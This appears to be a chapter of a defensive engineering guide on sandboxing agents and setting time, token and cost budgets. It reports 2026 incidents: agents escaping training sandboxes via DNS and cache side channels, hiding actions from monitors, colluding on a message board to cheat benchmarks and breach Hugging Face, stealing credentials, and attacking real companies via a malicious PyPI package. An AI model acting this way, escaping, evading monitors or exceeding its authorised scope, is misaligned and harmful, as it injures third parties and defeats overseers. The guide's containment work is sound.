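By September, OpenAI had cut off live internet access during the training of its frontier models. Agents practised on a stored copy of web pages and applications, which OpenAI calls an offline world. On September 20, an agent in a training run bypassed the restriction by exploiting a mistake in the DNS configuration. According to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*, the agent used DNS to communicate with an outside chatbot.

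Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. According to OpenAI, a person was reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown system failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours.

OpenAI had set itself stricter targets a month earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff would then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and would pause the activity if they couldn't. In September, the alert came well within its target, but the run continued for several times longer than the target for stopping it. An agent with access to private code could send all of it out in much less time.

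The DNS rules described earlier close this channel if the operator has configured them correctly. The automatic shutdown needs its own test, in which someone triggers it and checks that the run stops. It also shouldn't depend on the harness, so the host shuts down the overnight job.

OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models, then had teams of agents attack its research environments. It had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company said the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services", which gave the agents limited internet access.

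An agent doesn't request any of those services, so they wouldn't appear in a log of the hosts its task needs. An operator should therefore list every connection the machine makes, including those for its clock, log collector and monitoring software, and ask the same questions about each as about a package registry.

The attacking agents also escaped from virtual machines. They exchanged messages through a shared processor's cache by changing data in it and timing how long the data took to load. Network rules can't stop this because it involves no network traffic. An operator who has to keep two agents apart can run them on separate physical machines. OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added monitoring for attempts to collaborate.

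OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents found no internet route they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and it depends on the monitors working. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

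The offline policy remained in place in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using network perimeters to cut entire clusters off from the internet, and testing those perimeters with continuous attacks by OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

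### Evaluations that had the internet all along

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

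In four runs, the test's fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company instead, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

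The remaining run did the most widespread damage. Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It created a PyPI account and published a malicious package with the same name. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

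Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that everything was simulated. Anthropic thinks a prompt that correctly described the internet access might have changed Claude's behavior. An operator should therefore test a limit before describing it in the prompt, because an agent falsely told that it is isolated may be less careful.

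The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two affected organisations it had been able to contact hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure, though it also says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website during a test run by Irregular. Here too, the internet was open by mistake and the fictional target had the same name as a real domain. Meta and Google have also disclosed evaluations in which a connection that should have been closed was open.

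OpenAI's post also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which left the internet open so that agents could download tools. The prompt specified which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. AISI counted 19 events outside the intended scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI detected the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. During set-up, the organisers of such a test can download any tools the agents need and then close the connection.

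Sending a request to an unlisted host before each batch of runs would have exposed the open connections within seconds. When two companies share the work, their agreement should name the one that makes this check. The organisers can also reduce the damage from a missed mistake by giving every fictional company an address ending in `.test` or `.example`. Nobody can register a public domain with those endings, so a stray attack on such an address can't reach a real company. A test that involves publishing packages needs its own imitation registry inside the sandbox.

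### Whether the sandboxes were badly built

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the sandboxed agents access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". Much of the record supports the view that these were simply bad sandboxes. OpenAI's sandboxes shared credentials for a mirror and could reach its risky functions, and the company's staff let an evaluation continue after tracing an alert to it. The September escape began with a configuration mistake, and in the Irregular tests nothing blocked internet access.

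Keirstead goes slightly too far, because OpenAI says some jobs had to install packages. But a stored copy could have supplied most of those packages without giving agents a live connection to attack.

The other view is that allowlists now have to withstand more capable agents. OpenAI says its earlier models would stop at a sandbox restriction and return to the user, while a newer one often kept looking for a way out. A newer model can therefore escape through a weakness that was harmless with earlier models, even if the sandbox hasn't changed. The July agents also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, calls the incident a textbook case of loss of control but also faults OpenAI's internal measures.

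The disagreement matters because it is about whether ordinary good engineering is enough. A firewall around the mirror would probably have prevented the July attack, even with the mirror's flaws unpatched. The tests after the September escape are less reassuring, since agents found weaknesses in an environment that OpenAI had spent weeks hardening. However, few operators will face anything comparable, because OpenAI had told those agents to escape and, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, used hundreds of billions of tokens on the effort.

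The models in the July attack also ran without the safeguards that customers get. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production Codex harness and system prompt could cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate with a basic research prompt. OpenAI built this test after the incident, and it covered only one evaluation, so the figure may not hold for other tasks. The result still suggests that an ordinary coding agent is much less likely to attack a mirror than the agents in July were.

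Complete isolation is expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, says that physically disconnecting data centres would require research teams to work at sites around the world, and he doubts that the benefit would justify the cost. The developer running an agent overnight can't disconnect everything either, because the agent needs a connection to its model.

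An easier precaution is to assume that the agent has already taken over every service on the allowlist, and to limit what it could reach from those services. This leads to several changes to the overnight job.

| Permitted service | What an agent in control of it might reach | Limit outside the service |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Any address the mirror's server can contact | A firewall that allows only PyPI's two download hosts, or no internet connection overnight |
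| Git server | Build servers, and outside sites if the server can import repositories or send notifications | A firewall on the git server's outgoing traffic, and no automatic builds of `agent/` branches before review |
| Model provider | The web, through search tools that the provider runs | A broker that refuses requests to use those tools |

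## Setting time and compute budgets

Time and compute budgets limit the waste that file and network rules allow, but every quantity an operator might count leaves something out.

### What each counter misses

| Counter | What it measures | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time on the clock since a command or run began | Extra work done in parallel; jobs that continue on other machines |
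| Processor time | Time that processor cores spend running the agent's processes | Sleeping and waiting; work on other machines, including the model's |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Everything that local commands do |
| Model calls | Requests to the model | The size of each request |
| Tool calls | Actions the harness carries out for the model | Whatever happens inside each action |
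| Memory | Memory in use at one moment | Anything that adds up over time; files on disk |
| Money | Charges to one account | Charges to other accounts; charges the provider hasn't reported yet |
| Bytes sent | Volume of outgoing traffic | Its contents; a password fits in any allowance |

Limits on elapsed time and processor time catch different faults. The command `sleep 36000` occupies a tool call for ten hours but uses almost no processor time. A script that keeps four cores busy uses four hours of processor time for every hour of elapsed time.

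Total token use grows faster than the number of calls, because a harness usually sends the whole conversation again with each request. If the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per call, the hundredth call sends 200,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together send about 10 million. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total. For the same reason, a long test log adds more tokens to the total if the agent prints it early in the run.

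Even a count of model calls depends on how a call is defined. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that counts a request and its automatic retries as one call, and warns that its counters therefore don't show the exact number of requests or the amount billed. The runtime tracks many quantities separately, including bytes read from and written to files, data exchanged with remote tools, processor time and peak memory.

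### One inequality per resource

A budget is a list of limits, one for each resource. Let *u*ᵢ(*t*) be the amount of resource *i* that the run has used by time *t*, and let *B*ᵢ be the limit on it. The run may continue only while every inequality holds:

*u*₁(*t*) ≤ *B*₁, *u*₂(*t*) ≤ *B*₂, …, *u*ₙ(*t*) ≤ *B*ₙ

The run ends when it reaches any one limit. Most of the limits cap a total that only grows, but memory use rises and falls, so its limit applies at each moment.

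*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) limited agents to an hour, a million tokens and 200 messages for each problem. An agent that makes one tool call at a time adds two messages per turn, so 200 messages allow about 100 model calls. If those calls average more than 10,000 tokens, the run reaches the token limit before the message limit. The researchers also declared a cap of 200 tool calls, but they point out that it can't end a run by itself, since every tool call adds messages and the message limit is always reached first.

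At the deadline, the harness cancels the agent's loop and grades whatever answer exists. When the tokens run out, it blocks the next model call, but the previous call may already have exceeded the limit.

### Ending the processes as well as the agent

An operator needs one deadline for each command and another for the whole run. The command deadline stops a hung test without ending the run, and the run deadline stops an agent that keeps starting new commands. If the model can specify a timeout for a command, as in Codex, the harness should apply the shortest of that timeout, the operator's maximum and the time left in the run. Avanesyan and colleagues let a single command take up to two-thirds of the run, so one hung program could use up 40 minutes of a one-hour run.

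A program can outlast its command's deadline by running in the background. In a shell, ending a line with `&` starts the program without waiting for it to finish. The tool call returns immediately and its timer stops, but the program keeps running, and only the run deadline still applies to it.

Killing only the program that the harness started isn't enough either. Suppose the harness starts a shell, the shell starts the test suite, and the test suite starts a database. If the harness kills only the shell, the test suite and the database can keep running and may hold memory, occupy a network port that the next test needs, or send more requests.

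Linux can send a signal to a whole process group, which reaches most of these programs, but a program can leave its group. Killing the whole cgroup is more reliable, because a program can't leave its cgroup without permission. This still misses a container the agent started through the Docker socket, because the Docker service is that container's parent. Switching off the virtual machine ends everything inside it, but not a job the agent started on the company's build server.

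The control must be in place before the program starts, or a child process could escape it. Zhang's runtime puts a supervisor in charge of the process tree before starting any tool the agent has written for itself.

Killing a program suddenly can leave a half-written file or a locked repository. The harness can reduce this risk by asking programs to exit, waiting ten seconds, and then killing any that are still running. It shouldn't wait much longer, because a program can ignore the request.

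### Reserving before spending

Counting is harder when several agents share one budget. Suppose a run has 100,000 tokens left and two sub-agents, A and B, are each about to make a model call that may use 80,000. The table compares a program that only checks how many tokens remain with one that reserves tokens before each call.

| Event | Check only | Reserve, then settle |
|---|---|---|
| A asks to make its call | Allowed; the balance still shows 100,000 | Allowed; 80,000 set aside and 20,000 free |
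| B asks before A has finished | Allowed, because 80,000 is less than 100,000 | Refused or told to wait |
| Each permitted call uses 80,000 | 160,000 spent, which is 60,000 over | 80,000 spent and 20,000 free |

In the first case, both sub-agents followed the rules, and the balance was correct when each read it. Zhang's runtime offers both methods, a preflight check and a reservation. The preflight check rejects an operation that would exceed the remaining budget but sets nothing aside for one that fits. A reservation records the most that an operation may use before it starts, then replaces that figure with the measured amount afterwards. The program must read the balance and subtract the reservation in one indivisible step, or two sub-agents could still reserve the same tokens.

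Settlement returns the part of a reservation that a call didn't use. If A's call had used only 50,000 tokens, the ledger would have returned 30,000, leaving 50,000 for B. If the connection is lost, the provider may still have done the work and charged for it, so Zhang's runtime counts the full reservation as used unless it has a better measurement. It releases the reservation only if it can confirm that the operation never began.

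The runtime also counts each operation against the budgets of the agent that performed it and every agent above it, so creating more sub-agents doesn't increase the total budget.

Reservations can require a larger budget than the job ends up using, because the budget must cover the next call's maximum. Suppose a job has used 60,000 tokens and makes one last call, which sends 30,000 tokens and may return up to 16,000 but returns only 2,000. The job uses 92,000 tokens in total, but it needs a budget of 106,000 for the last call to be allowed. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this larger figure in *Bounded Autonomy* when they calculate budgets from past runs.

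### What a token budget did under attack

Chen and colleagues designed their system to defend against resource-exhaustion attacks, in which an attacker plants material that makes an agent waste tokens. The operator divides the task into subtasks beforehand. A trusted program outside the agent decides when each subtask is complete by checking the application's own records, such as an order database, rather than the agent's claims. Each subtask gets one token allowance, and the agent doesn't get another if it retries, restarts or changes its identity.

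A gateway handles every model and tool call, reserving tokens before each call and settling the count afterwards. It sets aside 10% of the run's tokens as a recovery pool, which never refills. If a subtask uses up its allowance or gets stuck, the system can make up to three attempts per run to resume it from that pool.

The experiments used these other limits:

- 2,100 seconds for a run and 120 seconds for a tool call
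- 100 model calls and 400 tool calls
- 100 steps

The researchers set the overall token cap separately for each model and type of task, but they don't give the figures.

The system was tested on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, most of them customer-service jobs for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. The comparison agent had the same subtasks, deadline and step limit but no token budget or gateway. The table gives the results for the Qwen3.8-Flash model at the highest intensity of each attack.

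| Attack | Tokens without the system | Tokens with it | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Up to four insertions of 128 KiB of text into the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of added text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

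The comparison agent stayed within its deadline and step limit, but the oversized tool result made it use five times its normal number of tokens. A time budget is therefore a poor substitute for a token budget. With the other model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system cut token use under the same attack by about 74%.

It is less clear which part of the system was responsible. The gateway also limits the size of tool results, and the recovery pool was the only part that Chen and colleagues switched off separately, so a simple size limit may account for much of the protection against oversized results. The attacks also used fixed text, so the experiments don't cover an attacker who learns how the limits work and adapts.

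With repeated insertions, the budget saved 62,000 tokens per task, but success fell from 57% to 43%. A tight budget may help an attacker who wants the job to fail, because wasting enough tokens will end the job.

### The limit that actually ends a run

An operator may set one limit and find that a different one ends the run. AOS-Bench, a test by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives agents a stream of tasks to complete on one shared machine. In its heavy workloads, 20 tasks arrive over the first hour. The agent's work was limited to 12 hours (43,200 seconds), but the connection to the sandbox had its own timeout of four hours (14,400 seconds). In one group of 15 heavy runs, all ended between 14,400 and 14,405 seconds. The paper's four-hour budget is this request timeout, and none of the runs with arriving tasks reached the 12-hour limit.

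When the researchers ran each task alone, the order was reversed, with the agent limit at 90 minutes and the request timeout at two hours. A limit can also exist without appearing in any settings file. No configuration set a time limit for grading, yet 54 grading runs ended at 10,801 seconds, apparently because of a default in the harness.

The prompt told agents that they had 8 GB of memory, and the container's records listed an 8 GiB limit, but nothing enforced it. Kimi-K3 exceeded the limit in six of its 15 heavy runs. The researchers could only withhold credit for tasks that an agent finished after going over. Parallel work made overruns more common. GLM-5.3 exceeded the limit in seven of 15 runs when it received all 20 tasks at once, compared with two of 15 when the tasks arrived gradually.

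An operator can find unexpected time limits by listing every timeout between the agent and the host, including those of remote connections and job schedulers. The program that ends a run should record which limit it applied. Otherwise, a run that a network service cut off may look like one that the agent finished.

More time doesn't always fix a run that ends too early. A version of GLM-5.3 that could work on only one task at a time left about 73% of the heavy tasks unstarted after four hours. Zhu and colleagues gave it ten hours, but this closed only 26% of the gap to the version that managed its own work. Allowing two tasks at a time within the original four hours almost closed it.

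### Choosing numbers from past runs

The best starting point for a time limit is how long similar jobs took when they succeeded. Averages are misleading because a few runs take far longer than the rest. In half of the 1,750 runs that Zhu and colleagues kept, the agent finished its work within about 40 minutes, but in a tenth it took more than two and a half hours. Those runs ranged from single tasks to workloads of thirty, so one limit would suit few of them.

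1. Collect runs whose results passed an independent check. Under four ways of scheduling GLM-5.3's work, between 9% and 23% of the tasks reported complete failed theirs.
2. Keep the runs that an earlier limit cut off, and mark their figures as minimums. Without them, every remaining run is shorter than the old limit, so the new limit will come out too low.
3. For each resource, find the value that 95% of good runs stayed within, then add a margin.
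4. Check how many good runs the whole set of limits would have ended. Three limits that each cut off 5% could together end as many as 15%.
5. Repeat this when the model, harness or type of task changes.

Chen and colleagues start from the 95th percentile, adjust it using tasks they left out of the calculation, and add 2%. Their adjustment needs at least 19 past tasks, and they say it carries no formal guarantee. An operator with only five past runs might start with a limit twice as long as the longest run and tighten it later.

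A single trial is weak evidence, because results can vary widely between identical runs. Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 tasks in three attempts at the same thirty-task workload.

The right time budget also depends on the model's speed. Under the one-hour limit that Avanesyan and colleagues set, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 15 of 36 runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in two of 36. Slow replies from the model providers count against the hour and may explain part of the difference. If a provider is slower at some times of day, the operator should base the budget on run times measured during the hours when the agent will work.

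Under the three attacks, the budgeted Qwen agent completed between 21% and 31% of tasks without the recovery pool and between 55% and 64% with it, which suggests how much a hard cut-off can reduce task completion. Recovery used less than 40% of the pool, which is under 4% of the run's overall token cap. The extra tokens don't explain all of the gain, because the system also restarted the agent with a clean conversation that left out material the system had isolated.

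The budget should also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that manage networks and computer systems, proposes giving each level of autonomy its own execution budget, permitted tools and required checks. A budget based on runs in which the agent only suggested changes may not suit an agent that makes them.

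### Telling the agent what remains

A model has no built-in clock, so either the harness has to put the time in the prompt or the model has to run a command to get it. The harness can add a line to each tool result, such as "3 hours 10 minutes and 6.2 million tokens remain". These figures should come from the program that enforces the limits, so that the notice always matches the real limit.

Avanesyan and colleagues state the time, token and message limits in the agent's instructions. They also tell the agent to produce a valid answer early and keep it valid while improving it. If the agent is cut off, it then loses only its latest improvements. A coding agent can do the same by committing its work whenever the tests pass.

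Every agent in the experiment received these instructions, so the results don't show how much they helped. A notice might also do harm by leading an agent to skip slow tests near the end. The operator can guard against this by rerunning the tests outside the agent's control.

The model can't read a warning that time is running out until the command in progress returns. If commands may take 30 minutes, a warning sent ten minutes before the end may be read too late. The gap between the warning and the point when ordinary work has to stop should be at least as long as the longest command allowed.

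An agent may ignore the warning or reach its token limit before the warning arrives, so the operator should reserve some time and tokens that ordinary work can't use. When the agent reaches any ordinary limit, the harness ends the session and starts a new one with a short prompt to save the work and describe what remains. The new session uses few tokens because it doesn't resend the night's conversation. It needs its own deadline, or the agent may use the reserve for more upgrades.

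As a last resort, an ordinary script can copy the project folder to the host without using the model at all.

### Budgets for the overnight job

All the figures in this example are invented. The company has records of 20 earlier upgrade jobs on similar repositories. Each produced a branch that passed its tests, and none reached the limits set at the time. The developer takes the 95th percentile of each quantity, adds about 15% to most of them, and rounds up.

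| Resource | Middle of past runs | 95th percentile | Limit for ordinary work | Extra reserved for saving | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 h 10 min | 8 h 40 min | 10 h | 45 min | Timer on the host |
| Processor time | 6 core-hours | 11 core-hours | 13 core-hours | 2 core-hours | Host |
| Tokens | 9 million | 17 million | 20 million | 1 million | Proxy on the host |
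| Model calls | 240 | 430 | 500 | 15 | Proxy on the host |
| Tool calls | 310 | 560 | 650 | 30 | Harness |
| Peak memory | 2.1 GB | 3.4 GB | 6 GB | Same limit | Cgroup in the virtual machine |
| Money | $7.20 | $13.60 | $25 in total | Included | Model provider |
| Bytes sent to the git server | 1.5 MB | 4 MB | 10 MB in total | Included | Proxy on the host |

The proxy already decides which requests reach the model provider, so it can also reserve and settle tokens. This is safer than relying on the harness, which runs in the same virtual machine as the agent's commands. Only the harness can count tool calls, so the limit on tool calls is weaker. At an average of $0.80 per million tokens, 21 million tokens cost $16.80, so the $25 limit should be reached only if the price is wrong or the proxy misses some calls.

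An eight-hour limit would have cut short two of the 20 good runs, and a seven-hour limit would have cut short four. The agent uses less than $2 worth of tokens an hour, so saving money is a weak reason to stop it early. The developer still wants a firm time limit because the results are needed by 8 a.m. and longer runs give an agent more opportunities to do things it isn't allowed to do.

Time also affects how the agent should work. Upgrading forty packages one at a time, with a twelve-minute test run after each, would require eight hours of testing. The prompt therefore includes instructions to upgrade up to five related packages together, commit each group that passes, and split a group only if it fails. Eight groups need 96 minutes of testing if they all pass, which leaves plenty of time for repairs.

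The test suite has a limit of 30 minutes because its slowest successful run took 21. Package installations get 20 minutes and other commands get five. The harness applies these maximums even if the requested timeout is longer. At most two sub-agents may work at once, each in its own copy of the repository, and the tokens they use count toward the run's single token budget.

| Time | What happens |
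|---|---|
| 7:00 p.m. | The set-up script runs, followed by the network tests |
| 7:30 p.m. | The agent starts and its ten hours begin |
| 5:00 a.m. | The harness adds a warning to every tool result |
| 5:30 a.m. | Ordinary work ends and the saving session starts |
| 6:15 a.m. | The host stops every process in the virtual machine, copies the repository to its own disk and switches the machine off |
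| 8:00 a.m. | The host deletes the machine, unless an alarm has cancelled the deletion |

The saving session is long enough for one full test run, plus 15 minutes to commit, push and write a report. If the agent reaches its token limit at 2 a.m., the saving session starts then and ends by 2:45.

The developer tests the limits in the afternoon with much smaller numbers. One command sleeps past its deadline, another starts a program in the background, and a third starts a program that leaves its process group. None of these programs should be running after the host stops the run. Two sub-agents then request 80,000 tokens each from a budget of 100,000, and the proxy should allow only one request. While listing the other timeouts, the developer finds that the connection the host uses to start the harness closes after four hours. That would have ended the job at 11:30 p.m., so the host now starts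 the harness as a background service.

The host also records which limit ended each run. If tonight's job reaches its token limit, the developer can record in the company's data that the job needed at least 20 million tokens.

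## What time and compute budgets contain and what they do not

The overnight budgets limit the job's waste to under eleven hours, 21 million tokens and $25. Evidence from the July incident suggests that a budget may also make an agent less likely to leave its task, although OpenAI collected it for another purpose.

### Running time, difficulty and the message board

During the ExploitGym evaluations, OpenAI gave its agents different allowances of reasoning tokens (the text a model writes while it works out what to do), some far larger than its products offer. OpenAI later found that agents with more reasoning effort joined the unsanctioned message board more often. Agents there mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of all tasks (198 of 898) but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

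OpenAI set the reasoning effort in advance to measure how capable the models were, but it only observed which agents joined the board. It doesn't say whether every effort level received the same tasks. If they did, task difficulty can't explain the difference in participation between levels, but it might explain all of it if the hardest tasks went more often to agents with large allowances. Participation rates by effort level for the unsolved tasks alone would help settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

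Agents also run longer on harder tasks. An agent stops when it solves its task, so the agents still working after a day are mostly stuck, and they have had more time to encounter the board.

Participation would rise with running time even if agents behaved the same way from start to finish. Suppose an agent has a constant chance *h* per hour of leaving its task. The chance that it has done so within *T* hours is

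1 − e^(−*hT*)

If an agent goes out of bounds at a constant rate of 1% per hour, the chance that it does so at least once is 4.9% after five hours and 9.5% after ten. Ten one-hour runs are then as risky as one ten-hour run, so a time limit helps only by reducing the total hours. Limiting each run helps more if the hourly chance rises during the run. OpenAI says its models often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time, which suggests that the chance does rise, but it gives no hourly rates.

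In their METR and Redwood Research report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point to the same two causes. Impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and budgets lasting several days gave them time to organise large projects. One agent that later coordinated the attack noted that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". But the investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so they could not tell whether shorter runs would have produced fewer such agents.

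### Stopping a blocked task early

In practice, it is better to end a task soon after progress stops than to let the agent use up its remaining time. The agent that started the main message board discovered that it could create folders on the package mirror, then worked for another seven hours before concluding that its task was impossible. It started the board only after that, by using a folder name to ask other agents for help. A limit of a few hours without progress would probably have ended the run before the agent asked for help.

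Early stopping wouldn't have prevented the agents from communicating, though. Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours before the main one, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so some were likely to find a channel quickly. 53 agents posted on the main board within three hours of its creation. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says agents had a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. Early stopping therefore works better on one isolated agent than on thousands that share a service.

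The operator also has to recognise a blocked task. The agent may report that the task is impossible, and the prompt should let it give this as a proper result. A long gap between commits that pass the tests is a sign from outside the agent and is harder to miss. In the company's invented records, no successful upgrade job had a gap longer than 1 hour 50 minutes. The developer tells the agent to push each passing group of upgrades, and the host starts the saving session if the git server receives nothing for two and a half hours. An agent could reset this timer with a useless commit, but the developer would see that in the morning. The developer also tells the agent that if three repairs to one package fail, it should keep the old version and explain why.

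The developer can test the rule during the day by asking for a package version that doesn't exist. The agent should report the problem, not search for another source. To find out whether shorter budgets also help, the company could run impossible jobs in a closed copy of the environment, randomly assign each a two-hour or ten-hour limit, and record when agents first try something forbidden. This takes many runs, because even if no agent tries anything forbidden in 50 of them, the true rate could still be about 6%.

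The choice of model may matter more than the time limit. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models exceed their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Astra may still exceed its scope on other tasks.

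Early stopping can also end runs that could have succeeded, because some tasks that seem blocked are merely hard. An organisation that wants to measure the most a model can do has to allow long runs and rely on the sandbox to contain them.

### Whether a tight budget encourages shortcuts

A short limit could backfire if an agent running out of time skips tests or breaks a rule. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) hypothesizes that agents put the task above safety rules when they calculate that they can't finish within their constraints, such as a small budget or a close deadline.

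*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents use risky tools under eleven levels of deadline pressure. At the lowest level there is no relevant deadline, at level 7 the deadline is one to eight hours away, at level 9 it is less than ten minutes away, and at level 10 it has passed. A deadline in a test scenario differs from a real budget notice, especially if the agent knows a later session will save its work, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

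The July records contain no direct evidence that tight budgets cause shortcuts. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, and one apparently crashed for good. But these agents were already trying to cheat, and others had recruited them because they had little time left. Another agent close to its end deleted a risky script minutes before submitting its answer because the script might make it fail. An agent with a very large budget left also agreed to sacrifice its run. OpenAI compared smaller and larger allowances of reasoning tokens, but only to see how often agents joined the message board, and agents with smaller allowances participated less. Neither investigation separated the effect of a budget running out from the effect of time already spent on a task.

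The developer can check the company's own records for this effect. If agents skip or weaken tests more often in the last hour than earlier in the night, the budget is probably too tight or the warning comes too late.

### Harm that finishes before the deadline

At 04:35 UTC on July 11, OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. Within 29 minutes, they had posted production credentials from Hugging Face's servers on the message board. A time limit short enough to prevent that would allow the overnight agent only two runs of its test suite.

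The later stages took longer. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 that day. By 19:32 they had found a private key for its code repositories, and according to OpenAI, they had administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A ten-hour limit would have stopped an attack like this before its last steps, but not before the agents had found the key.

A time budget reduces harm that grows the longer an agent runs, such as scanning networks, copying large databases or running up bills, but it does little to prevent harm from actions that take seconds, such as sending a password or deleting a table. The operator needs a limit that blocks those actions.

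### Many runs, each within its limit

Agents can combine their budgets if they can communicate. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent then assigned work to hundreds of agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to it.

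A limit on each run would have ended the founder's work, but not the project. With a ten-hour limit each, the 1,200 agents on the board could still have used 12,000 agent-hours in total.

Stopping many agents at once seems to have had more effect. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped together for reasons nobody has explained, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though disappointing results may also have contributed. The remaining agents still joined Hugging Face's private network that evening and downloaded its source code after midnight.

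The operator therefore needs a budget above the individual run. If *u*ᵢⱼ(*t*) is the amount of resource *i* that run *j* has used, and *C*ᵢ is the shared limit, then all the runs together must satisfy

Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ(*t*) ≤ *C*ᵢ

Zhang's runtime already does this for an agent and the sub-agents it creates. The July agents were separate runs with no common parent agent, so the shared account has to belong to the project or the company.

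Suppose the company starts similar overnight jobs on 60 repositories. If each has a $25 limit, they could spend $1,500 a night. A typical job costs $7.20, so 60 would cost $432. A shared limit of $600 would leave room for ordinary variation. The company should also cap the total agent-hours and the number of jobs that run at once. A job restarted after a failure should continue on its original budget. Otherwise, a scheduler could keep a stuck agent running indefinitely.

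A shared budget still doesn't stop agents from finding each other. The July agents first noticed one another because the mirror's cache showed which packages other agents had fetched. Some then left messages by requesting pages with invented names, which the mirror stored. Each job should therefore have its own cache, or at least be unable to list what other jobs have requested.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

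When the host deletes a virtual machine, everything the agent changed elsewhere remains. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the package mirror. It included an encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging login tokens. The new agents used these to make themselves administrators, which didn't require any program from the earlier runs to still be running.

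Credentials can also last much longer than the work they were for. On July 9, agents obtained one-year access tokens from the mirror. An agent with a ten-hour budget could leave such a token for agents that started months later.

Other leftovers take effect without further action by an agent. One group of agents replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's cache with their own version, so a later job that requested the real image could have run theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any job did. Other agents wrote scripts that waited for the grading program to start after the agents had stopped, then reported the program's actions to the board. At least one of these scripts revealed part of the command the grader used.

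In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories on the mirror and removed 22 administrator accounts.

The best remedy is a credential that expires with the run. On the overnight job, the git token expires at 6:20 a.m., five minutes after the host's final deadline. If the job ends earlier, the host immediately sends the git server a request to revoke the token. Revoking credentials worked against the July agents. After Hugging Face revoked access, one of them sent the others a message that its stolen token was invalid and that line of work was over.

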